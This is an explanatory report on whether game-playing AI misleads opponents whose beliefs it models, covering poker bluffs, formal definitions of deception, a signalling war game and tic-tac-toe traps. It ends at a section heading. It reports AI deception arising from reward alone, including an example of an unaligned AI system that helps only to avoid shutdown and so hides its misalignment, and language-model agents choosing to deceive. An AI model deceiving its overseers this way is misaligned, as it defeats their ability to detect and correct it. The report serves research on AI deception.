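# Whether game-playing AI misleads its opponents when it plans against a model of their beliefs

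## The question, the games and what counts as deception

A game-playing program chooses a move by estimating its consequences, including how the other player will reply. Many programs therefore have an opponent model, which is whatever the program uses to predict the other player. Suppose a poker program is rewarded only for the money it wins. On the last round of betting, it holds a hand that will lose if both players show their cards, and the pot is 100 chips. If the program checks (declines to bet), it loses the pot. If it bets 50, its opponent model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the other player will fold, which would give the program the pot. By that estimate, betting wins 100 chips six times in ten and loses 50 four times in ten. The average gain is 40 chips, compared with nothing for checking, so the program bets.

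In poker, a bluff is a bet with a weak hand that wins if the opponent folds a better one. The opponent presumably folds because the bet suggests a strong hand. A program can make such a bet even though nobody told it to create that impression and no term in its calculation represents it. The question is whether an agent that can predict how people interpret its moves, and whose only objective is to win, will start choosing moves because people will misread them. It is also unclear whether the answer should be the same for Tic-tac-toe or Go, where players have no cards to hide.

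Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, is a close real counterpart to the poker case. Its reward was to win as much money as possible, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Poker Artificial Intelligence with Noam Brown* (2017). Its makers, Sandholm and Brown (2017), likewise described it in *Science AMA Series* as always trying to maximise its expected value. Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even after a hand had exposed them. It still needed to bluff because, as its makers remarked, human players can pick up on the pattern if a program never does. A program can therefore have reason to bluff without predicting anything about the particular person it faces.

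Some researchers have deliberately rewarded deception. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) compared agents that pursued the ordinary rewards of a game with agents that received an extra reward for deceptive actions. This report is about agents that pursue only the ordinary rewards.

### What the players can see, and how they can play

Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which every player, human or program, sees the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of hidden information, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Sandholm and Brown explain that a player can work out the best play in a chess endgame from the position, without knowing how the players reached it, whereas the best play in one poker situation depends on the best strategy for the whole game. This is because a bet reveals information about the bettor's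 hand, and how much it reveals depends on which other hands the bettor would have bet in the same way.

A strategy is a rule for what to do in every situation that could come up in a game. It may include chance. For example, part of a poker strategy might be to bet every pair of aces and to bet a worthless hand one time in five. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper.

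Minimax play means choosing the move with the best guaranteed result against an opponent who makes no mistakes. A minimax player of Tic-tac-toe blocks a row of two even when the opponent is a small child who has not noticed it. Equilibrium play is the counterpart for games where players need to be unpredictable: each player follows a strategy, often a randomised one, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors that means playing each of the three a third of the time. Libratus aimed at an approximation of equilibrium, and its makers gave the attraction plainly: a player who follows an exact equilibrium cannot lose on average. (That guarantee belongs to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It does not carry over to a table of six.)

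Exploitative play departs from minimax or equilibrium play to profit from a particular opponent's predicted mistakes. If someone plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, playing paper every time wins an average of a quarter of a point per round, while equilibrium play would average zero. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Sandholm and Brown counted reading "tells" (involuntary signs such as hesitation) as exploitative play, and they agreed with the professionals that Libratus would not use even the time a person took to act. The bet in the opening case is exploitative because it depends on what this particular person is likely to do.

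### Predicting a move and predicting a belief

The 60 per cent in that case could come from two quite different kinds of model. One is a table of frequencies. The program has recorded that this person, or people in general, folded six times in ten when facing a bet of half the pot on the last round. The table doesn't include their reasons for folding.

The other is a belief model, an opponent model that represents what the other player thinks is true and how that changes after each move. Suppose the person holds a middling hand, which beats a bluff but loses to any strong hand. Before the bet, the person thinks the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and that it bets 80 per cent of its strong hands and 20 per cent of its weak ones. After the bet, the person should put the chance of a strong hand at 80 per cent. Calling costs 50 chips to win 150, so the chance of a weak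 hand must be at least 25 per cent for the person to break even. The person puts that chance at 20 per cent and therefore folds.

Both kinds of model recommend the bluff here, but they can differ when the person's beliefs change. Suppose the program had to show a bluff a minute ago, and the person now thinks it bets half its weak hands. By the same arithmetic, the person's estimate of the chance that a bet comes from a weak hand rises to about 38 per cent, and the person calls. A belief model can be updated at once, but a frequency table keeps recommending the bluff until enough failed bluffs have changed its average.

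The forum post *modelling deception* makes a similar distinction using two poker players, Alice and Bob. Bob can follow rules of thumb, such as "act confident with a bad hand", or he can use a model of Alice that predicts what she will conclude and do. A rule of thumb may work just as well for a single hand, but the post conjectures that Bob needs the model to keep deceiving Alice over many hands. It supports this conjecture with an informal argument and no experiment.

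### Three things an opponent can be wrong about

In a game, a person can have a false belief about a hidden fact, such as the card in the program's hand, or about the worth of a position or a move, as when they take a chess piece that looks free and lose the game for it. They can also be wrong about what the program will do next. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) gives an example of this last mistake from the video game StarCraft II, where the program AlphaStar learned to send forces towards an area as a distraction, without following up with an attack.

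This division sets the order of what follows, because the games allow different kinds of error. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden facts, and a patient adult can work out the value of every move, which removes errors of judgement too. Such a player can still guess wrongly where the program will go next, but the mistake does no harm because a minimax reply is safe against every continuation. Go has no hidden facts either, but it is far too large for anyone to work out, so even the best players can misjudge the value of a move, and a wrong idea of the program's plans can lead them to play in the wrong part of the board.

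Poker adds hidden cards, and a wrong belief about the agent's behaviour can hurt a player in a way that it can't in a board game. The person in the example thought that the program bet a fifth of its weak hands. If it in fact bets all of them, weak hands make up about 56 per cent of its bets, and each fold gives up an average of 61 chips. The person is wrong about both the card and the strategy, but the fold is bad because of the mistake about the strategy.

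### Whether the bluff is deception

People who disagree about whether the poker program deceives anyone often define deception differently. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional philosophical definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving doesn't require a statement. In an example of Kant's, someone tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. A bet can likewise be evidence from which the other player draws the wrong conclusion. Deception also has to succeed to count under this definition, so a bluff that the other player sees through is only an attempt to deceive.

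On this definition, whether a program deceives depends on its intent. The program with a belief model bets because it predicts that the person will conclude the hand is strong, and it would check otherwise. If a machine can intend anything, this program seems to intend a false belief. The program with the frequency table is a harder case. It aims for a fold, which depends on a false belief, but nothing inside the program represents that belief, so calling the belief "intended" stretches the meaning of the word.

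In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep the philosophers' formula but redefine its parts by behaviour, to avoid arguments about what goes on inside a machine. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of which variables in a game influence which others and what each player observes before deciding. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. An agent intends an effect if it made its decision in order to bring about that effect, and so would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. An agent deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the agent does not believe it.

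The worked example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It defends or retreats, and an attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreat. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. At one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender therefore gets 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would draw an attack and leave it with 1. The attacker never attacks, just as if it knew the defender was strong, but it would attack if it knew the defender was weak. When the defender is weak, the attacker therefore has a false belief in the required sense. The weak defender would have retreated honestly if no attack had been coming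 anyway, so all three conditions for deception hold.

The poker bluff works in nearly the same way. The person acts as though the program's hand were strong, and would have called on learning that it was weak. (A person with nothing, who would have folded anyway, was not deceived.) The program would bet a strong hand in the same way, so its behaviour gives no sign of believing that it holds one. Intention is less clear, because if the person were certain to fold, the program would win the pot equally well by checking or betting and would be indifferent between the two, whereas the weak defender strictly prefers to retreat. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) covers this tie by requiring only that the agent would not mind acting otherwise once the outcome was assured. By that test the bluff is deception whichever model the program uses, because the definition depends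 only on whether the program was aiming at the person's decision. Since the war game is also at equilibrium, a program with no model of the particular opponent can meet the definition too.

Park and colleagues go further, defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The definition requires a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human, but it does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. They apply it to Pluribus, a six-player successor to Libratus, which made a large bet without the best cards and drove five professionals to fold. Although one bluff would not be enough, a program that bluffs whenever the odds favour it shows such a pattern. Park and colleagues write that the false beliefs AI systems cause are easy to observe, but this seems doubtful in poker. An observer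 sees only a fold, and an experienced player may fold while knowing that some share of such bets are bluffs.

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) adapts both of these definitions but does not require success. Attempting to systematically cause a false belief to achieve some outcome is enough. With small changes, the opening case meets some of the four definitions but not others.

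| | Traditional definition | Ward and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a belief model bluffs, person folds a better hand | Yes, if programs can have intentions | Yes | Yes, as part of a pattern | Yes, as part of a pattern |
| Program with a frequency table bluffs, person folds a better hand | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, as part of a pattern | Doubtful |
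| Program with a belief model bluffs, person calls | No | No | Not in this hand | Yes, as part of a pattern |

None of them exempts a bluff because the rules of the game allow it. Everyone at a poker table has agreed to the possibility of bluffs, but a player can still end up with a false belief. That agreement bears on whether the bluff is wrong and, for some philosophers, on whether it is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Carson's view that two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits to each other are not lying, since neither vouches for the truth of what he says.

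Because the meaning of "deception" is disputed, "misleading move" here means a move that an agent chooses because of the false belief it should cause or keep in place, whether or not one calls that deception. This is narrower than the philosophers' "mislead", which includes accidents. The bluff from a belief model clearly qualifies. The bluff from a frequency table qualifies indirectly, because the program relies on the opponent folding, and the opponent folds because of the false belief.

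### Exploiting an error and causing one

A program can benefit from a mistake it did not cause. Suppose a person playing Go wrongly believes that a group of stones is safe. If the program attacks and captures the group, it exploits the error but does not mislead the person, because they were already wrong and the attack corrects them. If the program instead plays elsewhere so that the person will not look at the group until it is too late to save it, it prolongs the error. If it offers a stone that looks free to take but is not, it causes a new error.

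Philosophers' revisions of the traditional definition fit these cases fairly well. One widely held amendment counts it as deception to make someone keep a false belief that they would otherwise have given up, or been more likely to give up. This covers the delay and the offered stone but not the plain attack. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would also count knowingly allowing a person to remain in error. That may be reasonable between friends, but in a competitive game it would make almost every win over a weaker player count as deception. They also hold that deception can be unintentional, which would mean that even a minimax program with no opponent model deceives anyone who misjudges its moves.

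Exploitative play and misleading moves therefore overlap but are not the same. Against a person who calls too often, the most profitable adjustment is to stop bluffing and bet only good hands. This exploits the person without misleading them about any card. The opening bluff does both, because it uses the person's existing false belief that the program seldom bets weak hands to make them wrongly believe that this hand is strong.

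Deception is harder to distinguish from good play in board games. A move in Go may win because the person misjudged it, but it may also be the move a minimax player would have made against anybody. Whether the move was deceptive depends on why the program chose it, and Ward and colleagues concede that an agent's beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from its behaviour.

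## How a misleading move follows from maximising reward

### The planning loop

A program with a belief model can choose its move by scoring each available move. For each one, it predicts what the other player would then believe, predicts how someone with that belief would reply, and scores the result by its own payoff. It then plays the move with the highest score.

The prediction about belief normally uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the other player is unsure whether the program is strong or weak. Let P(strong) be the probability they gave to "strong" before the move m, and let P(m | strong) be how often they expect a strong program to make that move. After the move, their probability for "strong" is:

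P(strong | m) = P(strong) × P(m | strong) ÷ [P(strong) × P(m | strong) + P(weak) × P(m | weak)]

For the person in the opening poker hand, the rule gives (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is the 80 per cent that made them fold. Every number in that calculation is the person's own estimate, and none depends on the program's real hand, so a bet with a weak hand changes the person's belief exactly as much as a bet with a strong one.

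Now let b be the belief that follows the move, r a possible reply, h the program's real hand, and U the program's payoff. The score of the move is its expected value:

V(m) = the sum, over all replies r, of P(r | b) × U(h, m, r)

The belief affects the reply and the real hand affects the payoff, but the formula doesn't compare the belief with the hand. A term for deception would have to compare them, for example by adding points when b is far from the truth. The bluff scores higher without such a term, with 40 against 0 for checking.

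The bet still depends on the person's false belief. If a spectator told the person what the program held, the person would always call, because they have the better hand. The bet would then score −50, so the program would check.

With a strong hand, the same formula leads to the same bet. Betting scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120, compared with 100 for checking if the person then checks too. The bet truthfully suggests a strong hand, but the program would do better if the person mistook it for a bluff, because they would then call and lose another 50. A move scores higher when it gives the person a belief that leads to a better reply for the program, and in poker that belief is usually false.

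*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a learning method that calculates how an agent's behaviour will shift an opponent's beliefs over several rounds of approximately Bayesian updating. It then adjusts that behaviour to raise the agent's reward. The method has no hand-written objective for deception. Depending on the reward, the agent may push the opponent's beliefs towards cooperation, conceal information from the opponent, or confuse them.

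*Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) gives a more concrete case, a soccer game on a grid of three rows and five columns. Two players move at the same time, and each tries to carry the ball to the other's goal. One player can jump two cells down, but the other does not know this. The planner tracks the positions on the grid and what the opponent currently understands about the game. It uses both to decide when to switch from the play the opponent expects to a strategy that includes the jump.

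Shi and colleagues say that the planner maximises the "value of action deception", which they define as its payoff minus what it would get at equilibrium if the opponent knew about the jump. The amount they subtract is the same whatever the planner does, so this is equivalent to maximising the payoff, with no separate reward for deceiving. They did build some deception in by hand, since they consider only strategies that start out as the opponent expects and switch once. The planner's model of the opponent cannot predict what the opponent will do after noticing that something is wrong but before learning about the jump, so the method guarantees only a lower bound on the gain.

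### The war game

Ward and colleagues' war game shows the incentives of both players. The defender, who may be strong or weak, is the signaller here, and the attacker is the target. Adding the 2 for avoiding an attack to the 1 for the action that suits its type gives the signaller these payoffs:

| Signaller's type and action | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
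| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

In the equilibrium described earlier, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and both types defend. Seeing a defence therefore gives the target no new information, and by Bayes' rule its belief that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. The target earns 0.9 on average by sparing the signaller and 0.1 by attacking, so it spares the signaller. The target would attack after a retreat, so both types do better by defending. A weak signaller earns 2 instead of 1, and a strong one earns 3 instead of 0.

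The target was 90 per cent sure of facing a strong signaller before the move and is just as sure afterwards, so the weak signaller does not have to persuade it of anything here. Defending preserves the target's mistaken belief, which a retreat would have corrected.

How the target interprets a move depends partly on convention. The same payoffs allow another equilibrium in which both types retreat because the target would attack anyone who defended. A weak signaller then stays safe by retreating, which it prefers anyway, without trying to mislead anyone. But this equilibrium is rather implausible, because only a strong signaller could gain by defending, so a target that thought about it would have no reason to attack one that defended.

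Ward and colleagues work out only the case where the chance of a strong signaller is 0.9. If that chance falls to 0.4, both players have to randomise at equilibrium, because a weak signaller can't settle on either always defending or always retreating. If weak signallers always defended, the target would put the chance that a defender is strong at 0.4 and would attack. A weak signaller would then get 0 for defending and at least 1 for retreating, so it would retreat. But if weak signallers always retreated, only strong ones would defend, and the target would spare every defender. A weak signaller could then get 2 by defending, so it would defend.

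Let d be the share of weak signallers that defend. All strong signallers defend, so the target's belief that a defender is strong is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6d). The target randomises only if attacking and sparing are equally good, which requires this belief to be one half. That gives 0.6d = 0.4, so two-thirds of weak signallers defend.

Let a be the share of defenders that the target attacks. A weak signaller gets 2 × (1 − a) on average for defending. Retreating gives it 1, because only the weak retreat and the target attacks them all. A weak signaller randomises only if these two payoffs are equal, so the target attacks half of all defenders. A strong signaller still prefers to defend, because it gets 2 on average for defending and 0 for retreating.

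If the probability p that a signaller is strong is below one half, then by the same calculation a weak signaller defends with probability p ÷ (1 − p). For example, if one signaller in ten is strong, a weak one defends one time in nine. Misleading moves become rarer when there are fewer strong players to imitate, but they don't stop. The target still attacks half of all defenders, because that share depends only on the signaller's payoffs.

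The signaller gains much less from the misleading move in this version. A weak signaller averages 1, which is what it would get by retreating openly. A strong signaller averages 2, but would get 3 if weak signallers always retreated and the target knew it. Before learning its type, a signaller would therefore prefer to be bound to honesty, which would raise its average from 1.4 to 1.8. But it has no way to bind itself, and if it turned out to be weak and the target trusted it, it would have a reason to defend. Maximising reward can therefore lead to misleading moves even when the signaller would have been better off unable to make them.

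This version also shows how an explicit reward for deception would change play. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* gives agents a bonus of −log(ρ), where ρ is the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly an action suggests the agent's true role to another player. An action that points away from the true role has a ρ below 1 and earns a positive bonus. In the war game at 0.4, a weak signaller defends two-thirds of the time and a strong one always does, so ρ for a weak signaller that defends is two-thirds and the bonus is about 0.4. The weak signaller is indifferent between defending and retreating without the bonus, so adding it makes the signaller strictly prefer to defend. If it always defended, a target that noticed would attack every defender, and the weak signaller would earn 0 from the game itself instead of the 1 it would have earned by retreating.

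A 2025 survey, which shares the main title *AI Deception* with the paper by Park and colleagues, describes a general version of such a reward. In a "deceptive Markov decision process", the agent's reward depends both on how well it does the task and on what an observer concludes about its goals. The survey contrasts this with cases where deception emerges although nobody rewarded it, which is what happens in the war game.

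The case of 0.4 is also hard to classify under the definition of deception. After seeing a defence, the target thinks the signaller is equally likely to be strong or weak, which is hardly a false belief that it is strong. By defending, the weak signaller has raised the target's estimate of the chance that it is strong from 40 to 50 per cent, when a retreat would have lowered it to zero. Ward and colleagues treat a belief as either present or absent, but acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise.

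### When the incentive disappears

A misleading move raises the agent's reward only if the false belief changes the target's reply in the agent's favour. In the war game, the incentive to mislead disappears if the target can see whether the signaller is strong, if the target's reply does not depend on what it believes, or if both players want the same reply.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, compare the real game with an imagined one in which the target observes the fact before deciding. They prove that a signaller has an incentive to signal the fact if, at equilibrium, it has an incentive to influence the target's decision in the real game but not in the imagined one. It has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the target acts differently than it would have if it had seen the fact.

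If the target already observes the fact, the real game and the imagined game are the same. The signaller cannot have an incentive to influence the target in one game and lack it in the other, so it has no incentive to signal the fact and therefore none to deceive the target about it. In the war game, a target that could see the signaller's type would attack a weak signaller and spare a strong one, whatever the signaller did. A weak signaller would get 1 for retreating and 0 for defending, so it would retreat.

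This result applies to only one fact at a time, and a player who sees the whole board may still not know everything that matters. The opponent in the soccer game observed every position and could still lose because of a jump it did not know about. The proof also covers only equilibria, where each player responds as well as possible given what they observe. A chess player who sees every piece may not realise that taking one of them loses the game. The value of the capture is then in effect hidden from that player, and the proof does not rule out a mistake about it.

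Ward and colleagues also define a truthful policy as one that always leaves the target acting as though it had seen the fact. In a two-player game where the signaller has an incentive to signal, they prove that it has an incentive to deceive exactly when its equilibrium policy is not truthful. They also prove that a truthful signaller is best for the target, provided that the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. In the war game, the target averages 1 against an honest signaller, 0.9 when nine signallers in ten are strong and the weak always defend, and 0.6 at the equilibrium when four in ten are strong. The target could also average 0.6 there by always attacking, so the signal does not raise its average payoff.

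The main example has higher stakes for the signaller. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help, and a human then decides whether to shut it down. The system gains 10 if it avoids shutdown and loses 10 if it is shut down. If it helps, it gains 1 if it is aligned and loses 1 if it is not. If the human shuts down systems that do not help, an unaligned system gets 9 by helping and −9 by refusing. It therefore helps, and the human never finds out that it is unaligned, even though its payoff includes no term for what the human believes.

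The incentive also disappears if the target's reply does not depend on its belief. P(r | b) is then the same for every b, so the program can influence the outcome only through the direct effects of its move. A weak signaller gets 3 for retreating and 2 for defending if the target never attacks, and 1 for retreating and 0 for defending if the target always attacks. In both cases the weak signaller retreats, which is also the best move under an accurate model of the target.

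A program can have other reasons to influence a reply. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2012) describes four ways a move can matter to the player making it. The move can directly affect the player's payoff, change what the other player stands to gain, convey information the player has, or determine whether information reaches the other player. The paper builds on an earlier proof by Pfeffer and Gal that, under mild assumptions, a player has no reason to prefer any action if none of these applies. The first two need not involve a false belief about a hidden fact.

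A player who influences an opponent through information can do so truthfully. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a cautious player, A, who compares moves by their worst possible result. A can go left, where A gets 0 or 2, or right, where A gets 1 or 3. The other player, B, then picks between the two results. A goes right because the worst result there is better, B picks the result that is best for B, and A gets 3 while B gets 2. Now suppose B truthfully promises to pick the result worth 2 to A if A goes left. The worst result on the left becomes 2, so A goes left, and B gets 3 while A gets only 2.

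B has steered A to a worse result without creating any false belief, so a player can influence and even harm an opponent without misleading it. This does not contradict the proof that truth is best for the target, because B chooses which part of its plan to reveal, and A does not choose the best response to what B will really do. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where each player makes n two-way choices, B never needs more than n such promises to bring about any result that can be reached this way. With ten choices each, ten true statements are enough, although the game has over a million possible endings.

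Finally, the incentive disappears if both players want the same reply. A strong signaller and the target both prefer that the target does not attack, so the signaller has no reason to hide its type. Players never share this interest in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

In many situations, the players' interests conflict only some of the time. In the second game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the target has to guess a number from 0 to 2, and the signaller, who knows the number, sends a report. Nine times in ten, the signaller gains only if the guess is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the target guesses the next number up (counting 0 as the next after 2). The signaller maximises its reward by reporting truthfully in the first case and falsely in the second. Because most reports are true, the target should still follow them,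 which makes it right 90 per cent of the time rather than the third it would get by guessing at random, and so the occasional false report works.

The target's starting belief can matter as much as the conflict of interest. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI system's goal is always to prevent a nuclear launch, while a human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. The system can pass on or block an intelligence report that it has not read. If the human thinks an attack more likely than not, they will launch unless they learn otherwise, so the system passes on the report. If the human thinks an attack unlikely, they will launch only if the report changes their mind, so the system blocks it. With the same goal, the system is truthful in the first case and has an incentive to deceive in the second.

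The 2022 paper's definition is broader than "misleading move". It also covers an AI system rewarded for precise predictions that therefore gives a diamond's location in coordinates its human operator cannot understand, so the operator can only guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. Giving those coordinates does not count as a misleading move here, because the system gains nothing from the operator's confusion and did not choose the coordinates because of it.

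### Whether the agent needs a belief model

In the planning loop, the move leads to a belief and the belief leads to a reply. But the payoff depends only on the program's hand, its move and the reply, so a frequency table of replies can replace the belief. Even the table is unnecessary, because a program that records its average payoff from each move in each situation will learn that a weak signaller gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating. Both averages already include the effect of the target's false belief.

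*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* tested this by training a signaller with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, in which it tried out policies over several games and received only the ordinary payoffs. Without any measures to prevent deception, the signaller learned the deceptive policy in both the war game and the number-guessing game. The war-game policy consists of two instructions, to defend when strong and to defend when weak, so it cannot contain a hidden model of the target's beliefs.

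The experiment was small. The target followed a fixed equilibrium strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone could find the best policies by hand. The experiment shows that ordinary reward is enough to teach a misleading move, but not how often larger systems would learn one.

In a large neural network the distinction is less clear, because training on outcomes might produce something like a belief model that nobody designed. Language models can also write out their reasoning. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competed in a bidding game, and the researchers classified the intentions in the agents' written reflections. Even under "neutral" evolution, which did not steer the agents towards deception, Gemini chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. These agents described their deception as a choice, but a written reflection is weak evidence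 about what produced a bid. The signaller in the war game learned its misleading move without any reflection.

An explicit belief model makes a bigger difference when circumstances change, as it did in poker after the program had to show a bluff. A planner with such a model can also find a misleading move it has never tried. This ability may matter more when deception has several stages. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) contrasts a single bluff with building trust over time and then exploiting it.

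### Whether modelling causes deception

Modelling an opponent's beliefs is neither necessary nor sufficient for misleading them. The trained signaller misled its target without a belief model, and a planner with a perfect belief model would be honest if the target could see the planner's type. Whether a misleading move increases the agent's reward depends on the structure of the game, in particular on whether the opponent lacks information, acts on what they believe and wants to give a different reply from the one the agent wants.

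The claim that modelling causes deception is more reasonable for a single move. If the poker program bets because it predicts that the person will believe it has a strong hand, changing that prediction can change the move, so the prediction is part of the cause. But a program that learned to bluff from outcomes might make the same bet without making that prediction, so the prediction does not explain why bluffing is profitable.

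A model of the opponent can also reduce deception. In the war game at 0.4, the equilibrium signaller defends two-thirds of the time when weak, whoever it faces. If the real target is trusting and attacks only 40 per cent of defenders, defending brings a weak signaller 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for retreating. A signaller that predicts this accurately will always defend when weak, so it misleads the target more often than equilibrium play would. If the target is suspicious and attacks 60 per cent of defenders, defending brings only 0.8, so the same signaller will always retreat when weak and never mislead the target.

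## Tic-tac-toe, where everything is visible and can be worked out

A computer can play out every possible game of tic-tac-toe, of which there are only 26,830 if rotated and mirrored games count as one. A minimax program scores a win for itself as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then works backwards from the finished games. It takes the move with the highest score on its own turns and assumes the opponent will reply with the lowest-scoring one. All nine openings score 0, because an opponent who makes no mistakes can draw against any of them. The scores therefore don't favor any opening, and the program's choice may depend only on the order in which it lists the squares.

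The openings do differ in how easily an opponent can go wrong. Suppose the squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, row by row, and the program opens in corner 1. If the opponent replies on the edge at 2, the program takes the centre, 5, and threatens to complete a line at 9. The opponent blocks there, and the program takes 7, creating a fork: it threatens both 3 and 4, and the opponent can block only one. If the opponent instead replies in corner 3, the program takes 7, the opponent blocks at 4, and the program takes 9, threatening both 5 and 8. Forks like these beat seven of the eight possible replies, all except the centre.

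If the program opens in the centre, the four corner replies draw and the four edge replies lose. An edge opening also leaves four safe replies (the centre, the opposite edge and the two corners beside the opening move), and the other four lose.

Minimax ignores differences between moves that lead to the same result under best play. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) gives an example from the checkers program Chinook. People thought a line of play was winning for Chinook, but the program proved it was a draw. Chinook then made a move that led to an obvious draw, which looked like a bug. It had no way to pick, from equally good moves, the one most likely to lead its opponent into a mistake.

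### Choosing among equal moves

A trap is a move in a perfect-information game that a player chooses because the opponent is likely to answer it wrongly. The simplest way to make a minimax program set traps is to change how it breaks ties. *Searching with Opponent Models* (Donkers, 2003) describes such a rule by a researcher named Jansen. Among moves with the same minimax value, the program picks the one that leaves the opponent the smallest share of correct replies. In tic-tac-toe, only one of the opponent's eight replies is correct after a corner opening, while four are correct after any other opening, so the program opens in a corner. The rule doesn't worsen the program's result against a perfect opponent, since the program still considers only moves with the best guaranteed result.

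But counting the losing replies does not show how likely a person is to choose one. Suppose one opponent makes the first reply at random and plays perfectly afterwards. Another takes the centre whenever it is free, replies at random when it is not, and then also plays perfectly. If the program plays well after the opening, its chances of winning are:

| Opening | Replies that lose | Against a random first reply | Against an opponent who takes the centre if free |
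|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 0% |
| Centre | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Edge | 4 of 8 | 50% | 0% |

Opening in a corner is best against the random opponent but useless against the other one, which habitually takes the centre, the only correct reply to a corner opening. Against that opponent, opening in the centre is better because it takes away the square the opponent relies on.

A model by Reibman and Ballard, which Donkers also describes, ranks the opponent's possible replies from best to worst and makes each one less likely than the one above it by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, the opponent chooses an unsafe reply about 50 per cent of the time after a corner opening and about 6 per cent of the time after a centre or edge opening. Donkers objects that the model ignores how difficult a position is. The objection matters here because the centre is the only safe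 reply to a corner opening, but probably also the first many people would think of.

### Following the opponent's own judgement

Opponent-model search replaces such general assumptions with a prediction of what a particular opponent will play. Two groups, one in Israel and one in the Netherlands, developed it independently in 1993. The group in the Netherlands (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) described it as outwitting a fallible opponent by anticipating their errors.

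For each position s, the program keeps two estimates of how good the position is for the program. V(s) is its own estimate, and W(s) is its prediction of the opponent's estimate, so the opponent prefers positions with low W. Where the search stops, the program takes V and W directly from the two players' methods of evaluating a position. Everywhere else, it calculates them with two rules, in which s + m is the position after move m.

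The rule for W is ordinary minimax, carried out with the opponent's judgement:

- At the program's turns, W(s) = the highest W(s + m) over all moves m.
- At the opponent's turns, W(s) = the lowest W(s + m) over all moves m.

The rule for V uses W to predict the replies:

- At the program's turns, V(s) = the highest V(s + m) over all moves m.
- At the opponent's turns, V(s) = V(s + m*), where m* is the move with the lowest W(s + m).

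At the opponent's turns, minimax picks the move with the lowest V. Opponent-model search instead picks the move that looks best to the opponent, then scores that move with the program's own evaluation.

In an example from Donkers, the program can go left or right. Going left is worth 7 whatever model it uses. If it goes right, the opponent chooses between two positions that the program values at 8 and 6. Under minimax, going right is worth 6, so the program goes left. But the opponent, who wants the lower value, rates the same positions 6 and 7 and so would choose the first, which is worth 8 to the program. With opponent-model search, the program therefore values going right at 8 and does so.

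In Tic-tac-toe, the method can find the one gap in an otherwise sensible player's knowledge. Suppose a child always completes a line when possible, always blocks, and knows to answer a corner opening with the centre and a centre opening with a corner. When there is nothing to complete or block, the child prefers corners to edges, which is reasonable because three lines run through a corner and only two through an edge. The program opens at 1, the child takes 5, and the program takes the opposite corner, 9. The child could now hold the draw by taking an edge, but instead takes one of the two free corners, say 3, which threatens 7. The program blocks at 7, which threatens both 4 and 8, and the child can't block both.

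A second child has the same knowledge but prefers edges, so the program opens in the centre. The child answers in a corner and the program takes the opposite corner. The child now loses by playing any of the four edges but draws by playing either remaining corner. Each child's preference is right in one of these positions and wrong in the other, and the program picks the opening that leads to the position where it is wrong.

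The method has trouble when several moves look equally good to the opponent. Donkers notes that the safest course is then to assume the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the program. Against a child who thinks all eight replies to a corner are equally good, the program would therefore predict a reply in the centre, and all nine openings would be worth 0 again. To profit from random mistakes, the program has to weight the replies by their probabilities, as in the table. Donkers developed a similar extension, in which the program treats the opponent as a mixture of several known types.

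### What a wrong model costs

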